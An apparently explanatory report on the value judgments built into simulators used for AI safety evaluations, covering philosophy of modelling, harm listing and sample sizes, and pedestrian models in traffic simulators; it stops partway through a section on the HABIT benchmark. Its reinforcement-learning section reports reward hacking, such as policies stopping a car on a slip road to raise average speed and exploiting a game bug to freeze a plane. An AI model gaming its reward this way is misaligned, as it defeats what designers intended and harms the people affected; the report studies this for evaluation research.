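# Value judgments in the design of simulators used for AI safety evaluations

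## Why the contents of a simulation are a value judgment

A simulation-based safety evaluation is a test in which an AI system acts inside a computer program that imitates part of the world. Evaluators use the record of the runs to judge whether the system is safe enough for some use. The method is attractive because a simulated crash injures nobody and a program can repeat a rare situation thousands of times.

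In this report, the *simulator* is the program that runs the simulation, and the *system under test* is the AI system being evaluated. A *simulated agent* is anything else in the simulation that acts, such as a pedestrian or a buyer. The *population* is the people or groups that the simulation represents, with their shares and traits. An *outcome* is a quantity that the simulator records and can report. An *aggregate score* is a single number that evaluators get by adding or averaging outcomes over people, places or runs.

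Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on the pavements of a town. Its engineers simulate a high street, fill it with adults who walk at ordinary speeds, and record every collision between a robot and a walker. The result is 0.2 collisions per thousand kilometres, which looks good. In the real town, though, robots waiting for a gap in the traffic tend to stop on dropped kerbs, the small ramps that join pavement to road. A woman in a wheelchair who finds a robot on the ramp cannot get off the road, even though no collision has occurred. The simulated street has no wheelchair users and the program doesn't count blocked ramps, so repeating the test would never reveal this harm.

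The engineers had to choose which people to put on the street and which mishaps to count, and they could not have learned from any measurement of the town which ones deserved a place. A *value judgment* is a choice like this, which evidence alone does not settle because it depends on what or who matters.

### What to represent, and how

In *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, the philosophers of science Harvard and Winsberg (2022) use the term *representational decision* for any choice that helps to constitute a scientific representation. Some of these decisions concern what to represent, meaning which entities to include, and others concern how to represent those entities. For example, the designer of a simulated street decides what to represent when choosing whether to include wheelchair users, and how to represent them when choosing their speed, their turning circle and the data used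 to set both.

Harvard and Winsberg's leading example is a clinical trial. Researchers who choose to compare the drug adalimumab with methotrexate also decide that the trial will give no information about a third drug, sulfasalazine, however carefully they run it. Harvard and Winsberg treat the choice of study design, categories, data sets, probability distributions and parameter values as the same kind of decision.

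In practice, decisions about what to include in a simulation and how to represent it overlap. Modellers may leave out something they would like to include because they have no data on it. Winsberg and Harvard argue in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024) that this is still a choice. The modellers could instead use poor data or a rough estimate, or decide not to build the model because its results would be too incomplete to be useful. The robot engineers may have had no recordings of how wheelchair users move, but they still had to choose whether to guess, wait for data, or leave wheelchair users out of the simulation.

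Most of these decisions should be judged by their *adequacy for purpose* rather than their truth, since people don't call a study design true or false. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps. A map can show a line as orange when the real line is not, or as straight where the track curves, and still be good enough for finding a route. Printing two nearby stations as one dot would be a fault, because passengers would think they could change lines there without leaving the system. The purpose must specify what the users want to work out, how accurate the answer must be, and over what range of cases. For example, "safety" is too vague, but "estimating collisions between this robot and adult walkers, to within ten per cent, on dry pavements in daylight" is specific enough.

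A model can be quite inaccurate and still be adequate for its purpose. Winsberg and Harvard work through a very simple model of the Earth's energy balance that gives the planet a temperature of about −18 °C, when the actual figure is nearer 15 °C. The model is useless for predicting the Earth's temperature, but it is good for explaining why the Earth settles at a stable one. Sometimes a model needs a false value to be adequate. For example, a climate model may let the strength of gravity vary from equator to pole to make up for a centrifugal effect that it leaves out.

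People often use models that others built, which complicates the question of whose purpose counts. Harvard and Winsberg quote a health economist who said of one model's assumptions that "me and another guy made it up in a week", and who still came across people using them in a distant country. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool of evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. The same worry applies to simulators, which evaluators often inherit. It seems to be an objection to inheriting a purpose unexamined more than to the standard itself, because an evaluator can state her own purpose and ask whether the simulator serves it, provided that she can find out what is in it.

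### Two risks

A decision that can be inadequate carries a risk, which Harvard and Winsberg analyze using a scheme from engineering. The scheme distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger such as riding a motorcycle, from the hazardous event (the crash) and the harm (the injury). They use it to separate *representational risk* from the better-known *inductive risk*, a term that goes back to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

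| | Inductive risk | Representational risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Endorsing a factual claim | Making a representational decision |
| Hazardous event | The claim is false | The decision is inadequate for the modeller's purpose or for someone else's |
| Harm | Whatever bad consequences follow from endorsing the false claim | Whatever bad consequences follow from the inadequate decision |

Some philosophers, following Heather Douglas, use "inductive risk" to mean the risk of making a wrong choice at any stage of research. Harvard and Winsberg object that a choice of method cannot be wrong in the way that a statement of fact can. It can only be inappropriate, which they equate with being inadequate for its purpose.

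The robot case shows why the narrower usage is useful. "0.2 collisions per thousand kilometres with adult walkers" may be true, in which case the engineers took an inductive risk and avoided error. Their representational decision was still inadequate, at least for a town that wants to know whether its pavements will stay usable. If the council then concludes that the robots are safe for everyone, it endorses a false claim, and the time to prevent that mistake was when the simulated street was being designed. A representational decision can also do harm without causing a false belief. Harvard and Winsberg list results that are incomplete, irrelevant or distracting, and gaps in knowledge that are unjust. A trial that compares a new drug with a placebo can be entirely correct and still not show what doctors wanted to know, whether the drug works better than the one they already prescribe.

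### The argument in steps

The claim that a simulation's contents involve a value judgment rests on a short chain of reasoning.

1. No model can include everything. Builders have limited time, data and computing power, and a complete copy of the world would be no easier to reason about than the world.
2. What goes in follows from the purpose. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, describe a fisheries model whose builders adjust uncertain parameters until the output matches past observations of the fish stocks that managers need to predict. Had the managers cared about other quantities, the builders might well have chosen other values.
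3. Purposes express what somebody takes to matter. Weather forecasters work harder on rainfall and surface temperature at home than on the exact wind speed high above the ground, because rain and heat can cause people hardship.
4. So evidence alone does not settle what goes in.

The engineers can use evidence to estimate how many wheelchair users visit the high street, how fast they move, and how often a waiting robot would block a ramp. But deciding whether to record blocked ramps alongside collisions also requires a value judgment.

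The third step is the most open to challenge. Parker and Winsberg accept that some modelling is done mainly for the sake of knowledge, and they offer simulations of the early universe as a likely example. That exception probably doesn't cover safety evaluations, because "safe" means free enough of harms that matter to someone. Even if the purpose of preventing harm is given in advance, designers must still decide what counts as harm and how accurate the simulator should be. This answers a critic who says that only factual questions remain once the purpose is set. Winsberg and Harvard give the example of a climate modeller deciding whether to include the sources and sinks of carbon. Her decision depends partly on whether she would rather have a rougher model sooner and more cheaply or a better one later, and physics can't settle that preference.

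### Why more realism does not cure an omission

People who distrust a simulator usually ask for a more realistic one. This helps when something in the simulation behaves wrongly, for example when simulated pedestrians never stop to look at their phones, but not when the simulation leaves out certain people or outcomes entirely.

Winsberg and Harvard argue this point with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a simple epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed to infectious to removed, to argue for a 30-day lockdown around the peak of an epidemic. He calculated that the lockdown would reduce the share of people infected from 90 to 70 per cent and save more than five million lives in India. Winsberg and Harvard think the model is far too crude to support such numbers. But even if every prediction had been exact, they argue,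 the model would have been adequate only for an official who cared about nothing but infections, and not for one who also wanted to know how the lockdown would affect food supplies, schooling and deaths from all causes. The adequacy of a model therefore depends partly on what its user considers relevant.

Lumping things together has the same effect as leaving them out. Parker and Winsberg imagine an ecosystem model that treats several species as one because they play similar roles as predators and prey. The builders don't know that a group of people depends on one of those species for food. No matter how much the builders refine the behaviour of the combined species, those people can't use the model to learn how a proposed policy would affect their food.

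Comparison with real data can expose some omissions. If modellers leave out the fact that some people have many more contacts than others, they may mispredict the course of an epidemic, and real case counts can reveal the error. The omission of wheelchair users is harder to detect because it does not change the number of collisions with walkers. Ordinary validation compares a simulator's output with observations of the same quantities, and Parker and Winsberg point out that priorities influence which comparisons scientists make and how close a fit they accept. A simulator can therefore pass every check its builders thought of and still have such an omission. Parker (2024) notes in *Model Evaluation* that a model's quality may mean accurate and comprehensive representation or fitness for purpose, and that the choice affects whether evaluators must consider anything beyond the relation between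 the model and its target. Anyone who judges a simulator by its fitness for purpose must also consider its users.

### The case for neutrality

Defenders of the *value-free ideal*, a respectable opposing tradition, hold that scientists should do what they can to keep social, ethical and political values out of the internal workings of science, especially the weighing of evidence. They can accept nearly everything in the robot story and still deny that it shows anything troubling.

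On this view, the engineers chose to ask how often robots hit adult walkers, and others are free to ask about ramps. In the same way, failing to measure humidity does not make a thermometer biased. Rudner (1953) described this reply in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* before giving his own argument. According to the reply, everyone agrees that choosing a problem involves values, but the choice comes before the scientific work and is not part of its procedures. Parker and Winsberg themselves concede that, so far, the dependence of modelling results on values is a variation on the familiar point that what we know depends on what we thought worth investigating.

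Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

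Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let the users decide how to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a veterinarian could give to a monkey or a physician to a child. To illustrate his method with invented figures, suppose that the probability of a clean batch is 0.999 and that a successful inoculation has a value of 1, while infecting a monkey has a value of −100 and infecting a child −10,000. The expected value of inoculating the monkey is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9, so the veterinarian should go ahead. For the child it is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9, so the physician should not. Neither accepting nor rejecting the batch would suit both users, but a scientist who reports the probability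 lets each of them weigh the outcomes for themselves.

Applying this to AI evaluation gives an attractive division of labour, in which the evaluators openly choose a question and report a probability, and the town council supplies the values.

### Where neutrality runs out

Jeffrey listed "great difficulties" with his own position, including that it presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly given evidence confirms a hypothesis. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* accepts the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious. Harvard and Winsberg read him as leaving open whether the value-free ideal could be defended.

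Simulations face a simpler difficulty, which is that a probability helps only someone who needs to know about the outcome it describes. Jeffrey's example works because the physician and the veterinarian need the same hypothesis, that the batch contains no live virus. If the veterinarian were instead worried about an allergy that only monkeys get, the 0.999 probability would not help him, and neither would a more precise figure. A council that receives a carefully estimated probability of collision has the same problem with the ramps. It can apply whatever values it likes to the reported outcomes, but it cannot weigh one that nobody recorded.

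Parker and Winsberg go further and argue that values also affect the probabilities of hypotheses that the model does cover. On the textbook account a scientist updates her confidence in a hypothesis *H*, after new evidence *e*, in the light of all her background knowledge *B*:

p(H | e & B) = p(H | B) × p(e | H & B) / p(e | B)

For a complex system, nobody can carry out this calculation with the whole of *B*. Scientists instead calculate p(H | e & B′), where *B′* is a reduced body of information in which a model stands in for part of what they know. The model distorts some of that knowledge, and its builders tolerated more distortion where they thought less was at stake. With other priorities, they would have built a different model and obtained a somewhat different probability from the same knowledge and evidence. Parker and Winsberg imagine African countries that depend on global forecasts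 from North America and Western Europe, where no forecasting centre treats African rainfall as a high priority. People in those countries may get worse warnings of flood and drought, even though every forecaster reports probabilities in good faith.

Parker and Winsberg argue that scientists often can't correct for the distortion, because nobody knows what the correction should be in a model with many layers and many authors. Coarser reporting helps somewhat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a short list of phrases, such as "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent, and a small shift in the model results will often leave the phrase unchanged. But according to Parker and Winsberg, Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that the reporting itself requires a value judgment, because an adviser whose beliefs match none of the available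 phrases must still decide which to use.

Parker and Winsberg are explicit that the influence they describe does not rig results toward a conclusion the scientists want. A German weather service that gives priority to rain in Germany, for example, does not predict more rain as a result.

Choosing a question is legitimate and unavoidable, and the answer to a narrow question can be entirely objective, but the choice can still affect the result. Harvard and Winsberg borrow an example from Winsberg's earlier work: in 1925 most scientists gave a low probability to the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer, and a decision to fund a study would very likely have raised or lowered that probability. Readers of a safety evaluation also bring a question of their own. The council wants to know whether to allow the robots onto the pavements, but the engineers answered a narrower question when they built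 the simulated street. A thermometer's maker doesn't declare the room comfortable, whereas the engineers put the word "safe" on the cover of their report, which hides the change of question.

So an evaluator can report a probability neutrally, but only by stating that it is conditional on this street, these people and these counts.

### When the judgment is hidden

A value judgment in a simulation is *hidden* when it shaped the result but the evaluation report does not present it as a choice. It shaped the result if a different, equally defensible decision might have changed either the numbers or which harms could appear in them.

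A simulator can contain hidden value judgments even if nobody concealed them. Rudner warned of value decisions that scientists make "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and a team makes one when it copies a setting from an older simulator without thinking about it. An omission also reveals little about the people who made it. According to Winsberg and Harvard, it may mean that the builders thought a variable was unimportant, or that they thought it was someone else's job. Ordinary climate models leave out the economic costs of climate change, but this doesn't show that climate scientists don't care about those costs, since they expect economists to cover them. Readers of a safety evaluation can't rely on a comparable tradition of dividing the work, so the evaluation's report needs to make clear which reason explains an omission.

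Builders can disclose a value judgment by presenting it as a choice, without explaining every motive behind it, which they may be unable to do. For example, "We simulated adult walkers only, because we had no data on how wheelchair users move, and we did not record blocked ramps" discloses two judgments, even to a reader who thinks both are bad. "The simulated street contains 500 adult pedestrians" is a true description of the same test, but it hides both judgments because a reader cannot tell that the builders made any decision.

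## List the harms first, then test whether the simulation could show them

An evaluator can catch an omission like the blocked ramps by writing down the harms that worry her before she opens the simulator, then checking whether a run could ever show each one. If she starts from the simulator's output file instead, she will mostly think of harms that already have a column in it.

### Writing a harm down

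"Robots may obstruct disabled people" is too loose to check against a program. A usable entry names who gets hurt, the path by which the system under test hurts them, and the record that would show it. For the delivery robots, a list might begin like this:

| Who gets hurt | By what path | What would record it |
|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user crossing the road | A robot waits on the dropped kerb, so she has to stay among the traffic | Seconds that each wheelchair user spends in the road while a robot occupies the ramp |
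| A blind pedestrian | A robot stops across her line of travel and she trips over it | Falls, listed by type of pedestrian |
| A child | A robot blocks a driver's view, and the child steps out from behind it | All collisions between cars and pedestrians, with the positions of nearby robots |
| A shopkeeper | Robots queue at the door and customers walk past | Customers entering each shop per hour, with and without robots |

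In the child's case the robot touches nobody, so a program that logs only the robots' own collisions would miss the accident.

Whether a safety evaluation should count a shopkeeper's lost trade is a value judgment. The council can read a list of harms and dispute it, which is hard to do with the simulator's code.

Listing the harms first still leaves room for surprises, which are part of what makes simulations useful. People can list only the harms they have thought of, but the evaluator can write "any path" in the middle column and ask for the waiting time of every pedestrian. A trick that nobody foresaw will then show up as long waits, provided that the people who wait are in the simulation.

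### Four conditions for revealing a harm

A simulation can reveal a listed harm only if it meets four conditions.

1. It represents the people who get hurt, with the traits that expose them to the harm. A "wheelchair user" whom the program treats as a slow walker, able to step up any kerb, does not meet this condition.
2. The causal path exists. Robots must be able to stop on ramps, the ramp must be the only way onto the pavement, and the traffic must keep coming while she waits.
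3. The simulator records the outcome at a level where the harm is visible. A ramp blocked for four minutes disappears in an average over all pedestrians, but it stands out in a list of the longest waits.
4. There are enough runs for the harm to turn up.

The evaluator can check the first three by reading the code and the output format before running the simulation. Checking early is worthwhile because a simulation that fails any of them will report zero harm whether or not the robots are safe. She can calculate the number of runs needed with simple arithmetic.

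### How many runs are enough

Suppose that wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the people who meet a robot. The robot harms them in 5 per cent of encounters and harms everyone else in 0.5 per cent. Each run simulates one encounter, and the council will accept an average harm rate of up to 1 per cent. All these figures are invented. The average is

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0059

or 0.59 per cent, so the robot passes. Yet wheelchair users suffer about 17 per cent of all the harm. Their own rate could rise to 25.5 per cent, more than one encounter in four, before the average reached the limit.

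Reporting the rate of harm for each group separately helps only if each group appears often enough. In 1,000 runs that follow the real proportions, wheelchair users appear about 20 times. If 5 per cent of encounters with them cause harm, the chance that all 20 are harmless is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so more than a third of such evaluations would record no harm to wheelchair users. Twenty harmless encounters are weak evidence of safety, because an evaluator would see that result about one time in twenty even if the true rate of harm were nearly 14 per cent.

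For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harm, she needs the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05, which is 59 encounters with wheelchair users, or about 2,950 proportional runs. A single event shows only that the harm can happen. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the group's rate is below the council's 1 per cent, she needs 299 encounters without any harm, or about 14,950 proportional runs.

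She can use fewer runs by making a separate batch in which every encounter involves a wheelchair user. Fifty-nine of these runs give her as many such encounters as she would expect from 2,950 ordinary runs. She can then give that batch a weight of 2 per cent when she calculates the average. To do this she has to know which group to sample, which is another reason to write the list first.

If the simulation contains no wheelchair users, more runs only bring the measured rate closer to 0.5 per cent, which is better than the true average.

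### When the record is at fault

In some studies of *reinforcement learning*, the simulation included the people and the causal path, so whether it could show the harm depended on what the researchers measured. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the *reward*. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its *policy*. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they train the system on a stand-in, called a *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on what the designers wanted.

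Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking in four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front.
- In the COVID-19 simulator, it raises, lowers or keeps the current level of social distancing, on a scale of five stages. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. The population and infection data come from Austin, Texas.
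- In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, deciding on a dose every five minutes from the last four hours of readings and doses.
- The last is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulators, each faulty in one of three ways. *Misweighting* means the proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too little. An *ontological* error means the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time to measure congestion. A *scope* error means the proxy covers only part of the relevant area or period. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

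Pan and colleagues trained policies on each proxy and then scored them on a second reward, which they called the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
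| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
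| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the reward dropped suddenly when the networks passed a certain size and the policy began to behave differently. An evaluator who had tested only smaller networks and extended the trend would have missed the drop. The networks were tiny by present standards, so evaluators can infer little about current systems from the sizes at which the shifts occurred.

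The clearest case is a car that has to merge onto a highway. Under the proxy that rewarded average speed, smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the merging ones and no longer had to make room. Average commuting time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

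Average speed and average trip time can both rise when a car stops instead of merging. In an invented example, nineteen cars are on the highway and another is waiting to join. If it merges, all twenty travel at 23 metres per second and take about 43 seconds to cover one kilometre. If it stops, the other nineteen travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds each. The average speed rises to 23.75 metres per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. If the run ends at 300 seconds and the unfinished trip is counted as 300 seconds, the average trip time rises to 53 seconds.

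In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some policies used a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. A simulator can also contain exploits that don't exist in the real world, and a policy may look safe because it has found one.

### The true reward was also a choice

The stopped car counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues also calculated commuting time. If they had recorded only speed, the larger networks would have looked better. The true reward in these experiments was another formula that the researchers had picked, so evaluators who set out to measure the true reward would still have to decide what it is.

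Average commuting time can also hide a harm. In the invented example, stopping the car saves each highway driver about 3.5 seconds and delays the car's passengers by about 257 seconds. If there were 74 or more cars on the highway, travelling at the same speeds, stopping the car would improve average commuting time too. Recording the longest trip would reveal the stranded car on a highway of any size. Whether many small savings can outweigh one large loss is a question about welfare functions, which designers of economic simulators have to answer explicitly.

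The COVID-19 result is more open to dispute. The larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Many health officials would call that a success. Pan and colleagues classed it as misalignment because their true reward included the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public sees signs of infection, which may cause unrest. That concern is reasonable, but it did not come from the simulator. The example also shows that the three kinds of error overlap, since ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The practical difference for an evaluator is that she can change a quantity's weight after the runs are over only if the simulator stored that quantity.

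Flagging any behaviour that looks odd may not be a reliable substitute for naming the harms. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the merging task with the speed proxy, three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. Each scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, although one reached 88 per cent on the COVID-19 task. The labels "good" and "bad" also depended on the chosen reward, because one of the researchers assigned them by comparing the policies' true rewards.

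### What later researchers did with the same simulators

Later work has mostly tried to make policies safer when the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed usually means shorter trips. The paper therefore defines reward hacking relative to a *reference model*, a simulated human or policy that serves as a standard. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference model encounters, but a policy trained on that proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference model.

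Their remedy is to penalize a policy for reaching situations that the reference model rarely reaches. Comparing single actions is not enough, because a policy in the glucose simulator that gave only slightly less insulin at each step could still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward in three of their simulators, where a figure closer to zero is better.

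| Simulator | Reference model | Trained on the proxy alone | Best result with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty clearly works here. But Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues picked its best strength by looking at the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't pick the strength this way.

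Liu and colleagues drop the assumption of a single known target. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This is an advance for someone who is unsure which things in the simulation to value. It can't cover things the simulation leaves out, because each of those rewards is a function of the simulated situation and the action taken. If the simulated street has no ramps, no reward in the set can penalize blocking one. One version of their method has a milder form of this problem, because it considers only weighted sums of features that the designer has listed. Its advantage shrank when they tested it on rewards with features missing from that list.

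People could also supply the missing values directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects a proxy reward using preferences between pairs of runs, one from the policy trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy. The method matched or beat every alternative tested. However, the researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, because asking experts for so many would have cost too much. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a value the researchers had already written down. Human judges might object to something nobody had listed, but only if they could see it in the run.

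Another approach is to remove the harm from the reward and limit it separately. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diabetes control as its test case, describes the usual form, in which a system maximizes its reward while keeping an accumulated cost below a set limit. This prevents a large benefit from offsetting a large harm. Designers still have to decide what counts as a cost, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely shift the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

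### The glucose task, reversed

Researchers have used health risk and treatment cost in opposite roles in the glucose simulator. Pan and colleagues trained policies on a proxy reward for minimizing a medical measure of risk from abnormal glucose levels, and took the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. They reasoned that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment to the least risky one. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. With an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, they found that the safer treatment cost more overall. At those prices, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents more than one emergency visit per 4,200 units or so.

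The later papers swap the true reward and the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use health risk as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Liu and colleagues also train on expected patient cost and evaluate on health risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do the same, although they write that they use the "same environments and configurations" as the earlier papers.

The main text of the 2022 paper makes the reversal clear, but the paper's summary of the nine tasks is confusing. The summary gives the objective as "minimize health risk" and describes the fault in the proxy as "risk in place of cost". The appendices plot the results without defining the two rewards again. The software may always have treated cost as the proxy, and the 2022 text may have described it differently. Laidlaw is unlikely to have been unfamiliar with the 2022 paper, since Pan and colleagues thank Laidlaw for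 comments on their writing. None of the three later papers explains the change.

The change matters because it reverses which policy counts as the failure. A policy that spends more on insulin to keep the patient safer fails by the 2022 standard, while one that saves money but lets her risk rise fails by the later standard. Both policies could come from the same simulator, with the same patient and physiology, so making the simulator more accurate would not determine which one is the failure.

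The 2022 version describes a harm that the later one leaves out, though most readers will probably find the later one more natural because it treats a patient's health as the goal and money as a means. A patient who can't afford her prescribed insulin may ration it, but a simulated patient who takes every dose never will. An evaluator who started from a list of harms would include both illness caused by the system saving on insulin and illness caused by a patient being unable to pay for what the system prescribes. To show the first harm, the simulator needs to record the patient's glucose levels. To show the second, it needs to record the cost of her treatment and include a patient with a budget who skips doses when the money runs out.

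## Choosing who acts in the simulation: traffic simulators

The simulated glucose patient takes every dose because somebody decided that she would. Driving simulators require far more of these decisions, since a car is rarely alone on the road. Their builders choose whether the streets contain pedestrians, whether those pedestrians look before they cross, and what they do when a car keeps coming. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) reports that AirSim, a Microsoft simulator for cars and drones, comes without pedestrians. Unless an evaluator adds some, a test in AirSim can't show whether a car would hit one.

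Builders who do want other road users have four common ways to get them.

| Type of agent | How it moves | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | It follows a path and timing that the builder wrote in advance | Do anything the builder did not think of |
| Rule-based | It applies fixed rules to whatever is nearby, such as "slow down when the car ahead is close" | Hesitate, misjudge a gap or turn back, unless somebody wrote a rule for it |
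| Replayed | It repeats the recorded movements of a real person or vehicle | React to the system under test |
| Learned | It does what a model trained on recordings predicts a person would do | Behave reliably in situations that the recordings rarely contain |

The human drivers in the merging-car experiment were rule-based. Replayed agents look the most lifelike until the system under test does something the recorded driver did not. Suppose a recorded car followed a human driver through an amber light. If the system under test stops at the light, the replayed car hits it from behind, and the evaluator records a collision that no real driver would have caused.

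Learned agents can react, but they have trouble with the moments that a safety evaluation is about. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that crashes and near-crashes are scarce in recordings of ordinary driving, so a model trained on those recordings has few examples of people avoiding a collision to learn from.

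### A pedestrian who looks out for herself

The choice of simulated pedestrian can affect whether a car passes a safety test. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2026) put one car and one pedestrian at a zebra crossing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. The car approached at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away.

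The study tested two pedestrian models. CARLA's built-in pedestrian gets a destination and a top speed and walks there, with some simple dodging but no judgment about whether to cross. The other model, COMMOTIONS, imitates how people see an approaching car, judge the gap and start to move. Its settings can be adjusted to represent people who are slower or more cautious than others.

Cars hit the built-in pedestrian several times, mostly when it appeared 10 to 14 seconds ahead of them. They never hit the COMMOTIONS pedestrian with either of the two driving programs in the study. The COMMOTIONS pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10 per cent of runs when the gap was six seconds and in nearly all runs when it was eighteen, much as people do. The built-in pedestrian often crossed first regardless of the gap.

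The driving programs were the same throughout. A pedestrian who judges gaps well prevents some crashes, and the collision count credits the car for them. That may be fair if the evaluator wants to predict how many crashes will happen on a street full of alert adults. It is less fair if the evaluator thinks a car ought to be safe around a four-year-old or a man who has been drinking, since neither will do as much to prevent a crash.

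Wang and colleagues then created 100 COMMOTIONS individuals and searched for the timing that brought each one closest to the car. Eight of them passed the crossing point within 1.5 seconds of the car, which the researchers treat as dangerous. They used these eight to tune one setting in a simple driving program, the distance at which the car makes an emergency stop. For comparison, they also tuned it on eight random individuals, and on a rule-based "jaywalker" who may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. Each version of the car then met the same 100 pedestrians. In the table, the margin is the time between the car and the pedestrian passing the crossing point.

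| Pedestrians used for tuning | Shortest margin (s) | Average margin (s) | Runs with abrupt braking | Average time the car lost (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 | 2.48 | 83% | 0.12 |
| The eight riskiest individuals | 1.80 | 4.96 | 17% | 0.05 |
| Random individuals | 1.23 | 5.32 | 11% | 0.04 |
| The jaywalker | 1.62 | 5.52 | 38% | 0.25 |

Tuning on random people gave the smoothest ride but left one person with a margin of 1.23 seconds, which the averages don't show. Tuning on the eight riskiest people protected everyone in the test.

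Wang and colleagues consider the jaywalker version over-cautious because it brakes abruptly more often than the other tuned versions and loses more time. But the lost time is a quarter of a second per encounter, which plenty of parents would accept. The final test also favours their conclusion because all 100 pedestrians came from COMMOTIONS. None of them dashed out and then froze, so a car that had learned to cope with such people got no credit for it.

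### Real movements, without real judgment

Ramesh and colleagues also replaced simple pedestrians with more humanlike ones, and the number of collisions went up instead of down. To build their benchmark, HABIT (Human Action Benchmark for Interactive Traffic), they started with about 30,000 recordings of human movement. Most came from motion capture, which records the position of a person's joints over time. A keyword search of the written descriptions for walking and similar movements left 5,108 recordings. Human reviewers kept 4,730 of these, and software transferred the movements to the skeletons of CARLA's pedestrians.

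The benchmark has 110 routes and 12 kinds of weather. Each scenario contains 30 vehicles, 20 pedestrians with varied behaviour and 10 more as background. The pedestrians stand gesturing or looking around until the car under test approaches or another trigger occurs. Each pedestrian then crosses, tries to cross, or stays out of the road, depending on the recording.

Ramesh and colleagues tested three driving programs, InterFuser, TransFuser and BEVDriver. These are research planners from published papers, and no robotaxi company or carmaker runs its cars on them, so their scores are weak evidence about vehicles now on the road. All three had scored at or close to zero collisions per kilometre on the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard public test, with InterFuser at exactly zero.

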